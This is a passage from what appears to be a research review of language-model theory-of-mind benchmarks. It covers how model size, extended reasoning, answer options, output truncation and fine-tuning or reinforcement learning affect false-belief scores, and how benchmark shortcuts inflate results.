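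The models' average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, scored about 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who had each completed one passage for the 2023 study. Trott and colleagues tested whether model size, the amount of training text and instruction tuning predicted accuracy. Only size was a significant predictor, and accuracy rose about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

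Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with about 70B parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat OLMo 2 13B. These results give little support for the projection that a model ten times the size of OLMo 2 13B would match people if the trend continued. The two studies also disagree on the best size of OLMo 2, since Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the 32B model well ahead of the 13B one. They scored the models at an earlier stage of training and calculated the probabilities differently, which may explain the disagreement.

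Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. For every model, including the larger ones, knowing whether the character had seen the move still helped predict people's answers after the statistical analysis included those probabilities. People's answers depended on the character's knowledge much more than the probabilities predicted, although larger models came closer to the human pattern.

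People were also more likely to choose the first location after "thinks", but here the size of their bias fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. The bias was stronger in larger models, whereas Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no reliable increase with size. According to Trott and colleagues, exposure to language could explain how people respond to "thinks", but they found no evidence in these models that it fully explains how people track what others have seen. Neither study tested the strongest closed models, which may well do better.

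### When the ability appears during training

Size alone doesn't make a model sensitive to even first-order beliefs. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested copies of models saved at different points in training. They compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older open series trained on far less text.

| Models | Tokens seen in main training | Accuracy on the 192 passages |
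|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M, 1B, 6.9B and 12B | 0.3 trillion | around chance throughout |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | no clear improvement |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | improves late in training |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | improves late in training, the most of any model tested |

Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B are about the same size, but only OLMo 2 13B learned the task. OLMo 2 1B didn't learn it, despite being trained on more than ten times as much text as Pythia 12B. The two series were also trained on different text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount. But OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved only towards the end of training, with no change in size, which supports the conclusion that a model needs both enough parameters and enough text. The need for both may explain why Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of the amount of text, since they did not test for a combined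 effect.

Part of the late improvement in OLMo 2 13B came from the model naming the first location more often. Near the end of training, this change suddenly raised its accuracy on false beliefs with the implicit wording and lowered its accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks".

Rivière and colleagues also checked whether the model understood the events by asking for plain facts, such as where the object was at the start and who moved it. OLMo 2 13B generally learned to answer these questions before the belief questions, as one would expect if belief tracking builds on understanding the story.

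However, the model was bad at naming the person who first put the object down, and tended to name the one who moved it later. It also made mistakes about what the mover believed. In the story about Ed, Seana moved the keys herself, so she must know that they are in the study. When passages like this ended in "Seana thinks", the model favoured the first location, and did so more strongly when the other character had a false belief. It seems to have detected that somebody in the story was mistaken without reliably tracking who.

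### Why gradual gains can look sudden

Hi-ToM's joint accuracy at the fourth order requires five correct answers, and FANToM's All score requires about a dozen. Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored OLMo 2 less strictly, counting a passage as correct only if the model was right with both wordings.

Such scores can make steady progress look sudden. The table shows how the scores change when errors are independent and accuracy on each question rises in equal steps, as it might if each tenfold increase in model size added ten percentage points.

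| Accuracy on each question | Both of 2 | All 5 | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 1% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 7% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 28% |

Accuracy on each question rose by ten points from each model to the next, but on the score that requires 12 correct answers, the first three models look equally incapable and the last seems to have gained a new ability. Real errors are rarely independent, which makes the curve less extreme, but its general shape remains. A sudden jump in joint accuracy or in the All score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model unless accuracy on single questions jumps too.

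Counting the more probable of two words as the model's answer can also make a gradual change look abrupt. OLMo 2's accuracy on false beliefs with the implicit wording was 4% at 7B and 54% at 13B. If the 7B model assigned only a slightly higher probability to the incorrect location in most passages, a small shift in its probabilities would be enough to change many answers. But Rivière and colleagues found abrupt shifts in the probabilities themselves late in the training of OLMo 2 13B, so not every jump is an artefact of scoring.

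### Size and effective order together

None of these studies varies model size and effective order together while holding training data fixed. Lu and colleagues compared sizes on fourth-order questions, but their script rarely produces questions of full effective order. HOPToM (You et al.) controls effective order, but the two open models in the study, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, are nearly the same size and come from different developers. The Pythia models come closest to holding training data fixed, since every size was trained on the same number of tokens, but they can't do the first-order task.

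A suitable experiment would test several sizes of one well-trained model series on HOPToM's certified questions and controls. If larger models improved equally on both, the gain would probably come from reading long questions and complicated plots more accurately. A larger gain on the certified questions would suggest that size helps a model distinguish several people's perspectives. The closest evidence so far is the Qwen3 results by belief order, which show almost no gain on belief questions between 8B and 32B.

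## Whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning, in which a model writes more before it answers, has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but the evidence from theory-of-mind tests is mixed. Some reasoning models do worse on Hi-ToM than the same or closely related models without extended reasoning, but extended reasoning triples accuracy on HOPToM's certified fourth-order questions.

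### Reasoning models on Hi-ToM

Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones. The Qwen3 models allow the cleanest comparison because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model but differ in later training. The table gives Hi-ToM accuracy with reasoning, followed by the difference in points from the non-reasoning counterpart.

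| Model | 0 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8 (+0.9) | 76.2 (+11.2) | 50.8 (−9.2) | 29.2 (−34.1) | 19.6 (−41.2) | 54.9 (−14.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 (+0.4) | 67.9 (+1.2) | 42.1 (−10.8) | 24.6 (−13.3) | 20.8 (−15.9) | 48.1 (−7.7) |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 (+2.9) | 77.5 (+14.6) | 60.0 (+5.4) | 57.9 (+20.0) | 44.6 (+4.2) | 68.0 (+9.4) |

R1, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B all do at least slightly better with reasoning on factual and first-order questions. From the second order on, R1 and Qwen3-8B do worse with reasoning, and the loss grows with each order, while Qwen3-32B still does better with it at every order.

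The other two benchmarks show smaller differences. ToMATO tests understanding of first- and second-order mental states in conversations between role-playing models, and the non-reasoning model scored 0.5 to 5.7 points higher in every comparison. On ToMBench, a broad test of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions, the reasoning models always scored higher.

OpenAI lets users set how much effort its reasoning models spend on an answer. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest setting and 69.3% at the highest. The setting made almost no difference on ToMATO or ToMBench. Comparing settings gives better evidence than comparing two models, because the model and the questions stay the same.

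### A baseline that already includes some reasoning

Gong and colleagues report two Hi-ToM scores for the same non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 scores 69.4% in their main table but 66.5% in a figure about chain-of-thought prompting, and Qwen3-32B scores 58.6% in the table but 52.5% in the figure. In the same figure, the scores with chain-of-thought prompting are 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 64.7% for Qwen3-32B.

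For both models, the score in the main table is exactly the average of the two scores in the figure, so the table probably combines the direct and chain-of-thought versions of each question. If so, the models were told to write out their steps for half of the "non-reasoning" answers.

Compared with direct prompting, Qwen3-32B gains 15.5 points from extended reasoning and 12.2 from chain-of-thought prompting, so simply asking for written steps brings most of the benefit. Some of the 12.2 points could come from conflicts between the two copies' answer keys. In 2023, He et al. found that chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4 little, but their printed prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, whereas the prompt printed by Gong et al. asks for the analysis first.

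### Overlong reasoning

Gong and colleagues' first explanation for the losses is that the models reason for too long. R1's wrong responses on Hi-ToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and long wrong responses become more common as the belief order rises. This pattern alone doesn't show that length causes errors, because a hard question could lead to both a long response and a wrong answer.

Limiting the length of a model's reasoning is a better test of whether longer reasoning helps. When Qwen3-8B reached a set number of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the researchers ended its reasoning and made it answer. It scored 70.6% with a limit of 1,500 tokens, 48.1% with its normal reasoning and 55.8% with reasoning off. The best limit varied with the model and the benchmark.

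They also tried Slow-to-Fast, a method that adapts to each response. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they are about to recheck something or change approach. A program counts these words and replaces the third with an instruction to answer. This raised Hi-ToM accuracy from 57.1% to 70.1% for a 32B Qwen model trained on R1's output, and from 48.1% to 55.7% for Qwen3-8B. Two smaller models trained on R1's output gained about five points each, and Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing. On ToMBench, the method made little difference or lowered the score slightly.

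Reasoning can also be too long outside theory of mind. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's accuracy peaks at a certain reasoning length and then declines.

### Matching the options

Another possible cause is the list of 15 containers that comes with each Hi-ToM question. Gong and colleagues observed models going through the options and looking for reasons to choose one, instead of working out the answer from the story. When they removed the options, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning.

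Their second method, Think-to-Match, hides the options until the model has finished reasoning. It also uses the "wait" counter. Accuracy improved on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where many answers are reasonable and a model may settle on one that isn't listed. In one ToMBench question, Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. A model that reasoned without the options concluded that the smile meant they should go to the park, but the nearest option was about making new friends. Hiding the options therefore works best when the story contains the exact answer.

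It is odd that answer options should hurt reasoning models in particular. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested models on other subjects with the answer options but no question. It reports that every reasoning model did better at this than every non-reasoning one, and that Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. Hi-ToM's options are all containers, such as "green crate" and "blue bathtub", so they offer few clues of this kind, but a model can still spend a lot of text checking them.

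Answer options also affect models that don't use extended reasoning. On HOPToM's control questions, You et al. found that adding seven options lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy from 38.8% to 26.0% but raised Claude Opus 5.5's from 32.5% to 96.5%. They also intervened inside two open models to block access to the paragraph that settles the answer. With options, this weakened correct answers only about half as much as without them for Gemma 4 31B, and about a third as much for Qwen3-32B. Both models evidently got part of the answer from the options.

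### Were the answers cut off?

A limit on output length could explain many of these results even if the reasoning was sound. Gong and colleagues say they capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could set a limit. English text averages four to five characters per token, so that cap is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the range where R1's errors cluster. A response that reached the limit would end before the model gave an answer and would presumably be marked wrong.

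If a share $u$ of the responses end without an answer and the model is right on a share $a$ of the rest, its score is

$$(1-u)\,a.$$

R1 scored 69.1% without the options and 54.9% with them. If unfinished responses explain the whole drop, about 21% of its responses with the options would have been cut off. For o3, the drop from 83.8% to 69.3% would require about 17%, if the limit applied to o3 and included its hidden reasoning.

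Cut-off answers would also account for several other findings:

- Losses grow with order, because models write more about deeper questions.
- Removing 15 options shortens the reasoning, so more responses finish in time.
- A limit of 1,500 reasoning tokens helps Qwen3-8B much more than the "wait" counter does, because only the limit makes it answer every time.
- R1 scores 19.6% at the fourth order, less than a respondent who followed just one person would get on the simplest stories.

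However, according to the caption of the figure on token limits, the models' original scores were obtained without a limit. If that is right, the 1,500-token result is strong evidence that long reasoning lowers accuracy. The appendix doesn't resolve the contradiction, because it reports how long the responses were but not how many ended without an answer. The pseudocode for both methods ends generation at a maximum length, whether or not the model has answered, but doesn't specify that length.

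Truncation is therefore a plausible explanation, not an established one. Counting the responses with no final answer would settle most of the question.

### More effort, more false beliefs

Kim and colleagues also varied the effort setting in their 2025 study. They used ParaphrasedToMi, a version of ToMi with more varied wording, and scored false-belief and true-belief questions separately.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
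|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's accuracy rose 37 points on false beliefs and fell 37 points on true ones. It answered more often as if a character were mistaken, but was no better at distinguishing false beliefs from true ones. Chain-of-thought prompting shifted GPT-4o in the same direction, though it also raised the model's average accuracy by 7.5 points. More reasoning effort improved o1's overall accuracy, entirely through gains on true beliefs.

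The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the task. On MMToM-QA, which asks what a person searching a home believes and wants, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 55.0% at low effort to 71.5% at high. Overall, Kim and colleagues found that the reasoning models wrote much more about mental states than about facts, but longer output wasn't associated with better performance.

### HOPToM with reasoning

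Collapsed layers and answer options cannot affect the result on HOPToM's certified questions. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models in You and colleagues' main tests.

| Order | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 73.5 | 90.3 | not reported |
| 2nd | 44.6 | 62.0 | not reported |
| 3rd | 43.6 | 49.8 | not reported |
| 4th | 20.0 | 39.3 | 60.5 |
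| 5th | 21.9 | 34.8 | 57.9 |

The chain-of-thought scores cover only the narratives, while the direct scores also include the dialogues. The scores with extended reasoning probably include both, since the narratives alone would give four scores on 100 questions each, which cannot average 57.9%. This difference in coverage is too small to explain gains of 36 to 40 points over direct prompting.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped some models much more than others. On fifth-order questions, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 41% accuracy and GPT-6 Sol 44%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at its direct-prompting score of 14%.

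Even with extended reasoning, the models got about 40% of the deepest questions wrong. You et al. had the models use extended reasoning only to record who knew what, and left the rest to a program. Accuracy rose to 83.2% at the fourth order and 85.8% at the fifth. Many of the models' earlier errors came from having to combine the perspectives themselves.

More computation alone doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. You et al. also tested TimeToM and RecToM. RecToM, the prompting method from *Mind the Perspective*, builds the outermost person's view of the story, then the next person's view within that one, and so on. It used about 165,000 tokens per story and TimeToM about 86,000, but both averaged 55% accuracy over all five orders, the same as chain-of-thought prompting. Both did better than chain-of-thought at the fourth and fifth orders, by 6 to 9 points, and worse at the first.

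*Mind the Perspective* reports 100% accuracy for RecToM on 400 Hi-ToM questions with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. You et al. measured 61.3% to 79.8% on the full set with their four models. Because of the conflicting answer keys, a model that answers consistently cannot score 100% on the full set, so at least part of the difference must come from which questions and answer keys the researchers used. The two groups may also have applied the method differently.

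### Reworded tasks

Small changes to a familiar story, such as making a container transparent, used to make language models fail, as Tomer Ullman showed for GPT-3.5 in 2023. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests whether reasoning makes models less fragile. It uses new tasks based on the same kinds of change, along with three older tests: Sally-Anne stories, the Strange Stories (about lies, sarcasm, bluffing and the like) and the Imposing Memory Task.

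They graded both the answer and the reasoning behind it, with half marks for a near miss or a changed answer. The table gives the percentage of available marks, averaged over the categories in each test. Claude was the only model they could run both with and without thinking.

| Test | Claude, thinking | Claude, no thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, second-order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
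| Strange Stories | 95 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Imposing Memory, mental states | 100 | 88 | 94 | 88 | 94 |
| Reworded tasks | 71 | 50 | 68 | 64 | 64 |

Thinking helped Claude most on the reworded tasks and made no difference on the two easier tests. In one reworded task, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that Claude could solve the problem but didn't do so reliably, and that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a new kind of social reasoning.

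The evidence for this is thin. There were only 14 reworded questions, and the whole 21-point difference comes from six where Claude got half marks without thinking and full marks with it. The procedure also differed, because De Haan and colleagues asked "Why?" only when Claude's thinking was off, which gave it a chance to abandon a correct answer and lose half a mark.

Nearly every model failed on two of the changes. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes back, because it is on the suitcase and not inside it. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the scene. Claude may instead have recognised the familiar plot and overlooked the change. It got no marks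 on these questions with or without thinking.

De Haan and colleagues reprint Kim and colleagues' benchmark results as further support, and in these the reasoning models do especially well on FANToM. But de Haan and colleagues leave out the results for chain-of-thought prompting, where GPT-4o beat every reasoning model except o1-preview. Much of the reasoning models' apparent advantage comes from comparing models that wrote out their reasoning with models that didn't.

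De Haan and colleagues propose a direct test of their interpretation, which is to let the base model try each question many times. If its chance of success on one try is $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A base model that is right 30% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries. If reasoning raised its single-try accuracy to 90%, it could be making an existing ability more reliable. However, a model guessing between two containers would also succeed at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time, so the test needs questions that are hard to guess.

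### Length, format and model generation

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps comes from recent models answering open-ended questions that depend on several separate events. The evidence that it hurts is strongest for 2025 models answering multiple-choice questions, though the length limit may have been too short for them to finish. These studies differ in length limit, answer format and model generation, so comparing them can't show which matters most.

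In one study, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score but raised Qwen3-32B's, although both models belong to the same generation and answered the same questions in the same format. Model generation can't explain that difference, but the smaller model may have reasoned less efficiently and reached the limit more often. The answer format also has a large effect, since removing the answer options raised R1's score by 14 points, though some of that gain could again come from shorter responses.

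Newer models don't always score higher. With chain-of-thought prompting on Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.3% in Gong and colleagues' tests, while its successor DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62.5% in You and colleagues' tests. A study's prompts, answer keys and settings can evidently affect scores as much as a newer model generation does.

The gain from longer reasoning also depends on the questions. V3 probably used a shortcut to get its high fourth-order score on Hi-ToM, and working through every perspective would replace that shortcut with a longer procedure in which each step can go wrong. Hi-ToM also leaves the strongest models little room to improve, since o3 at its lowest effort was already within five points of the 88.5% limit for consistent answers. On HOPToM's fourth-order questions, direct answers were right only 20% of the time, so extended reasoning had far more room to raise accuracy.

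## What training on the benchmarks shows

Researchers can also study a benchmark by training a model on similar stories and measuring how much its score rises. Training on 3,200 examples with at most three nested beliefs raised a 0.5B-parameter model's score on fourth-order questions from 23.8% to 85.8%. The model may have learned to follow nested beliefs, or to exploit a regularity in how the script builds its questions.

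### How ExploreToM finds hard stories

Much of the training data in these studies comes from ExploreToM. Its program updates a record of everyone's beliefs after each action in a story. To find stories that a particular model fails on, Sclar and colleagues use A* search, a standard method for finding a good path through a very large number of options. The search favours partial stories $s$ with a low value of

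$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s).$$

Here $g(s)$ is the share of first-order questions about the story that the model answers correctly, and $h(s)$ is a penalty of at most 0.1 for partial stories that are unlikely to meet the user's specifications, such as having three people and two rooms. The program estimates this penalty by trying 50 random continuations.

The stories from the search are only slightly harder than those from simple selection. When Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random and kept the hardest, using the same number of tests, the model scored two points higher than on the stories from the search.

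Unfiltered random stories make poor training data, because in at least 78% of them all the characters have the same beliefs. Sclar and colleagues found that a model improved most on ToMi when its training stories had at least one question whose answer depended on which character it named.

Sclar and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on 79,700 ExploreToM questions with their answers. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 75% to 81% on BigToM. Its F1 score on OpenToM rose from 0.39 to 0.46, but its score on FANToM stayed below 1%. The large gain on ToMi is unsurprising because ExploreToM includes every type of action in ToMi. They attribute the FANToM result to length, since FANToM conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens and the training texts had at most 300.

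### Reinforcement learning and plain fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues generated 2,000 training questions of orders zero to three with Hi-ToM's script and added 1,200 from ExploreToM. They trained five Qwen2.5 models on this set in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program scored each response only on its format and answer, not on the quality of its reasoning. Training then made the higher-scoring responses more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answers without any reasoning.

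The table gives the percentage of correct answers after reinforcement learning and then after fine-tuning.

| Model | New fourth-order questions | Hi-ToM | ToMi | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 85.8 / 88.2 | 70.8 / 81.0 | 54.3 / 77.8 | 93.3 / 89.7 |
| 1.5B | 89.3 / 86.2 | 79.2 / 80.5 | 75.9 / 76.3 | 90.1 / 93.5 |
| 3B | 88.2 / 92.7 | 81.2 / 87.0 | 80.2 / 79.6 | 93.4 / 95.8 |
| 7B | 82.8 / 94.0 | 83.3 / 87.3 | 74.0 / 80.9 | 91.7 / 96.0 |
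| 7B-1M | 94.5 / 93.7 | 84.5 / 86.5 | 81.1 / 81.1 | 92.3 / 95.1 |

Fine-tuning does at least as well in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the small differences mean little. For example, the fine-tuned 7B-1M model scored 86.3% on the fourth-order questions after 800 examples, 64.7% after 1,600 and 93.7% after 3,200.

Reinforcement learning affected written reasoning differently depending on model size. The 1.5B model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its Hi-ToM accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The 7B models' responses stayed about the same length, and the 7B-1M model usually tracked who had seen what.

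In one printed example, Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William leave a room in that order, and the tomato is in the red envelope until Ella has left. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks it is. The 7B-1M, 3B and 0.5B models all correctly answer the red envelope, but their reasoning differs. The 7B-1M model goes through the departures, while the 3B model leaves Benjamin out of the chain. The 0.5B model's entire reasoning is "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

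Lu and colleagues tested whether the 7B-1M model's longer reasoning was useful by giving it to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% when they removed the closing sentence of the reasoning. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini followed the reasoning, because the text can reveal the answer before the closing sentence. In the tomato example, it gives the red envelope as the place where Ella believes the tomato is several times before the end.

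GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of the models' reasoning from 0 to 1. It gave DeepSeek-V3 0.83 and the trained 7B-1M model 0.72, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored 36 points lower on the fourth-order questions. Highly rated reasoning was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score.

Fine-tuning also reduced the models' scores on school mathematics problems almost to zero, while reinforcement learning changed those scores by less than three points. Fine-tuning had probably trained the models to answer immediately, which severely reduces accuracy on multi-step arithmetic but not on Hi-ToM.

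### Why one rule could be enough

The earliest-leaver rule would explain why training on questions up to the third order is enough for fourth-order questions. In a Hi-ToM story without claims, the answer is always where the object was when the first person to leave, among those in the chain, left. A model that has learned this rule for three names only has to check one more name, without working out what one person thinks another thinks.

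An even cruder rule works well on deep questions. It ignores the names in the question and always gives the object's location when the first of five people left the room. In a one-chapter story without claims, a randomly chosen chain of $k$ names includes that person with probability $k/5$, so the rule correctly answers at least 20% of first-order questions and 80% of fourth-order questions. If each person has a 50% chance of moving the object, the expected scores rise to those in the last column of the table.

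Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on Hi-ToM questions of selected orders. The other columns give their results.

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on fourth order only | Trained on orders 1 to 3 | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st order | 65.8 | 35.0 | 73.3 | 39 |
| 2nd order | 48.3 | 52.5 | 77.5 | 61 |
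| 3rd order | 29.2 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 78 |
| 4th order | 34.2 | 85.8 | 94.2 | 90 |

The model trained only on fourth-order questions lost 31 points on first-order ones, and its scores are close to those calculated for a respondent who never reads the names. This doesn't prove that the model learned to ignore the names, and the calculation leaves out claims and longer stories. But a model that had learned to work through four people's perspectives should still be able to work through one person's.

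The model trained on orders one to three must have learned something better, since it answered 73.3% of first-order questions correctly. It did best on fourth-order questions, which it wasn't trained on. Sarangi and Salam take this reversal of the expected difficulty as evidence that the model exploited patterns in the stories. That is plausible because, under the earliest-leaver rule, deeper questions have fewer possible answers.

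### Does the skill carry over to other stories?

In their main experiment, Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one for every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 training questions from each benchmark used. They used OpenToM, FANToM's list questions and fourth-order Hi-ToM questions only for testing. The table gives some of the results.

| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM, two-choice | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM, lists |
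|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chain-of-thought) | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each model improved greatly on the kind of question it was trained on but hardly at all on the others. The clearest example is FANToM, where the model learned to answer two-choice questions about who believes what but got no better at listing who knew something in the same kind of conversation. Sarangi and Salam conclude that small models don't learn a general theory of mind this way. They infer that the models learned shortcuts, but they didn't search the training data for any.

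Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, did search for shortcuts and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They showed a language model a sample of questions with their answers and asked it to propose simple rules. They then ran each rule as a program on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted the correct answer.

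Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM failed this audit, out of eight datasets. In ExploreToM, naming the only or most prominent room is correct for 98% of questions about rooms, and naming the last container mentioned is correct for 72% of questions about containers. Together these two rules get 87% of the questions right.

Some of the other rules are weaker evidence because they apply only to factual questions. For ToMi, Zhong and colleagues count it as a shortcut to name the last container when asked where an object "really" is, and the first container when asked where it was at the beginning, but both are correct ways to answer those questions. One of the FANToM rules also applies only to factual questions.

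For Hi-ToM, they report that a single rule gets 99% of third- and fourth-order questions right. The rule is that the answer is where the object was when the "outermost agent" left. In the tomato story, the outermost agent would be Gracie, who left when the tomato was in a bucket, so the rule as worded would give the wrong answer. They probably mean the first of the named people to leave. Even then, the rule would need to handle public claims to reach 99% on stories that contain them.

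### Training on data that passed the audit

Zhong and colleagues then trained models on the four datasets that passed. One of them, OpenToM, had been used by Sarangi and Salam only for testing. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on OpenToM after training on about 2,800 of its questions.

| Training | First-order | Second-order | All, including attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
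| Fine-tuning on answers | 95.0 | 77.3 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 92.7 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 95.0 | 87.7 | 89.1 |

Here, reinforcement learning with written reasoning beats fine-tuning, whereas Lu and colleagues mostly found the reverse. On location and multi-hop questions, the advantage comes entirely from those about second-order beliefs. Zhong and colleagues argue that the advantage doesn't show up on a dataset with shortcuts, because a model can learn a simple rule equally well from the answers alone.

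GPT-5 also changed a few words in each test story so that the correct answer changed, for instance from "like" to "dislike". These edits lowered accuracy on OpenToM by 17 points for the fine-tuned model but only 8 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model rely more on the details that determine the answer.

The scores may still overstate how well the training works on new stories. OpenToM has only 696 stories, and Zhong and colleagues don't mention keeping training and test stories apart when they describe how they sampled the questions. If they drew both sets of questions at random, most of the test questions were about stories that were also used in training.

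Performance on another dataset is a better test. After reinforcement learning on OpenToM, the model scored 70.4% on ToMATO, up from 67.5%, and 71.0% on ExploreToM, up from 62.0%. Fine-tuning on the same data lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8% and raised the ExploreToM score only to 63.5%. The larger gain from reinforcement learning was on ExploreToM, which failed the audit and where better tracking of rooms and containers would help even without better reasoning about beliefs. The gain on ToMATO, which passed the audit, was about three points, compared with 43 on OpenToM itself.

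### What the two studies disagree about

Both groups trained Qwen2.5-7B with similar rewards and found that training on ExploreToM lowered its Hi-ToM score. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the score fell from 43.6% to about 35% with every training method they used. All three of Sarangi and Salam's training datasets failed the audit, so their result is what Zhong and colleagues would expect.

They disagree about the cause. In their title, Sarangi and Salam blame small models and reinforcement learning, but their experiment can't distinguish a weakness in the method from one in the data. Zhong and colleagues show that the data matter, since training on OpenToM carried over to other datasets better than training on ExploreToM did. Their gains on those datasets are too small to establish a general theory of mind, and they didn't test the model on FANToM's lists, where Sarangi and Salam found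 no improvement. They tested nothing beyond second-order beliefs because they found no deeper dataset without shortcuts.

The audit doesn't explain all the results. Sclar and colleagues raised Llama's Hi-ToM score by 29 points by training it on ExploreToM. They used almost 90 times as many examples as Sarangi and Salam. Llama also started from only 30%, so some of its gain may have come from simply learning to follow the stories. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters.

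A dataset can also pass the audit and still contain shortcuts, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. In OpenToM, the observer always thinks the mover shares the observer's belief about where the object is. A rule based on this pattern covers only some of the questions, so it can easily fall short of the 20-point threshold.

### From first-order training to deeper questions

Zhong and colleagues also trained a model on only OpenToM's first-order questions. Its accuracy on second-order questions rose from 45.7% to 74.3%, compared with 65.3% after fine-tuning. But a model can answer half of the second-order location questions by treating them as first-order questions about the observer, so the gain is weak evidence that the model learned to nest beliefs. In Sarangi and Salam's tests, training on first-order Hi-ToM questions raised second-order accuracy by 8 points and lowered fourth-order accuracy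 by 7.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained small networks from scratch, which removed the influence of earlier training. The main network had 0.37B parameters. They trained only on first-order questions, more than a million of them, about Sally-Anne stories with four to six people and three or four containers. After training, the main network was nearly perfect on first-order questions. With three containers, it scored 56% to 79% on second-order questions and 46% to 69% on third-order ones, depending on the number of people and how often they met.

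Wang and Wang compare these scores with random guessing among the containers and conclude that the network generalised to deeper beliefs on its own. That comparison is too easy. In their stories, the answer to a nested question is always what one of the named people believes. A respondent who picks one of the $k$ names at random and reports that person's belief is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{1}{q},$$

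where $q$ is the number of containers. The second term covers cases where the chosen person is the wrong one but happens to believe the same thing. The table compares this with the network's average over the six story settings.

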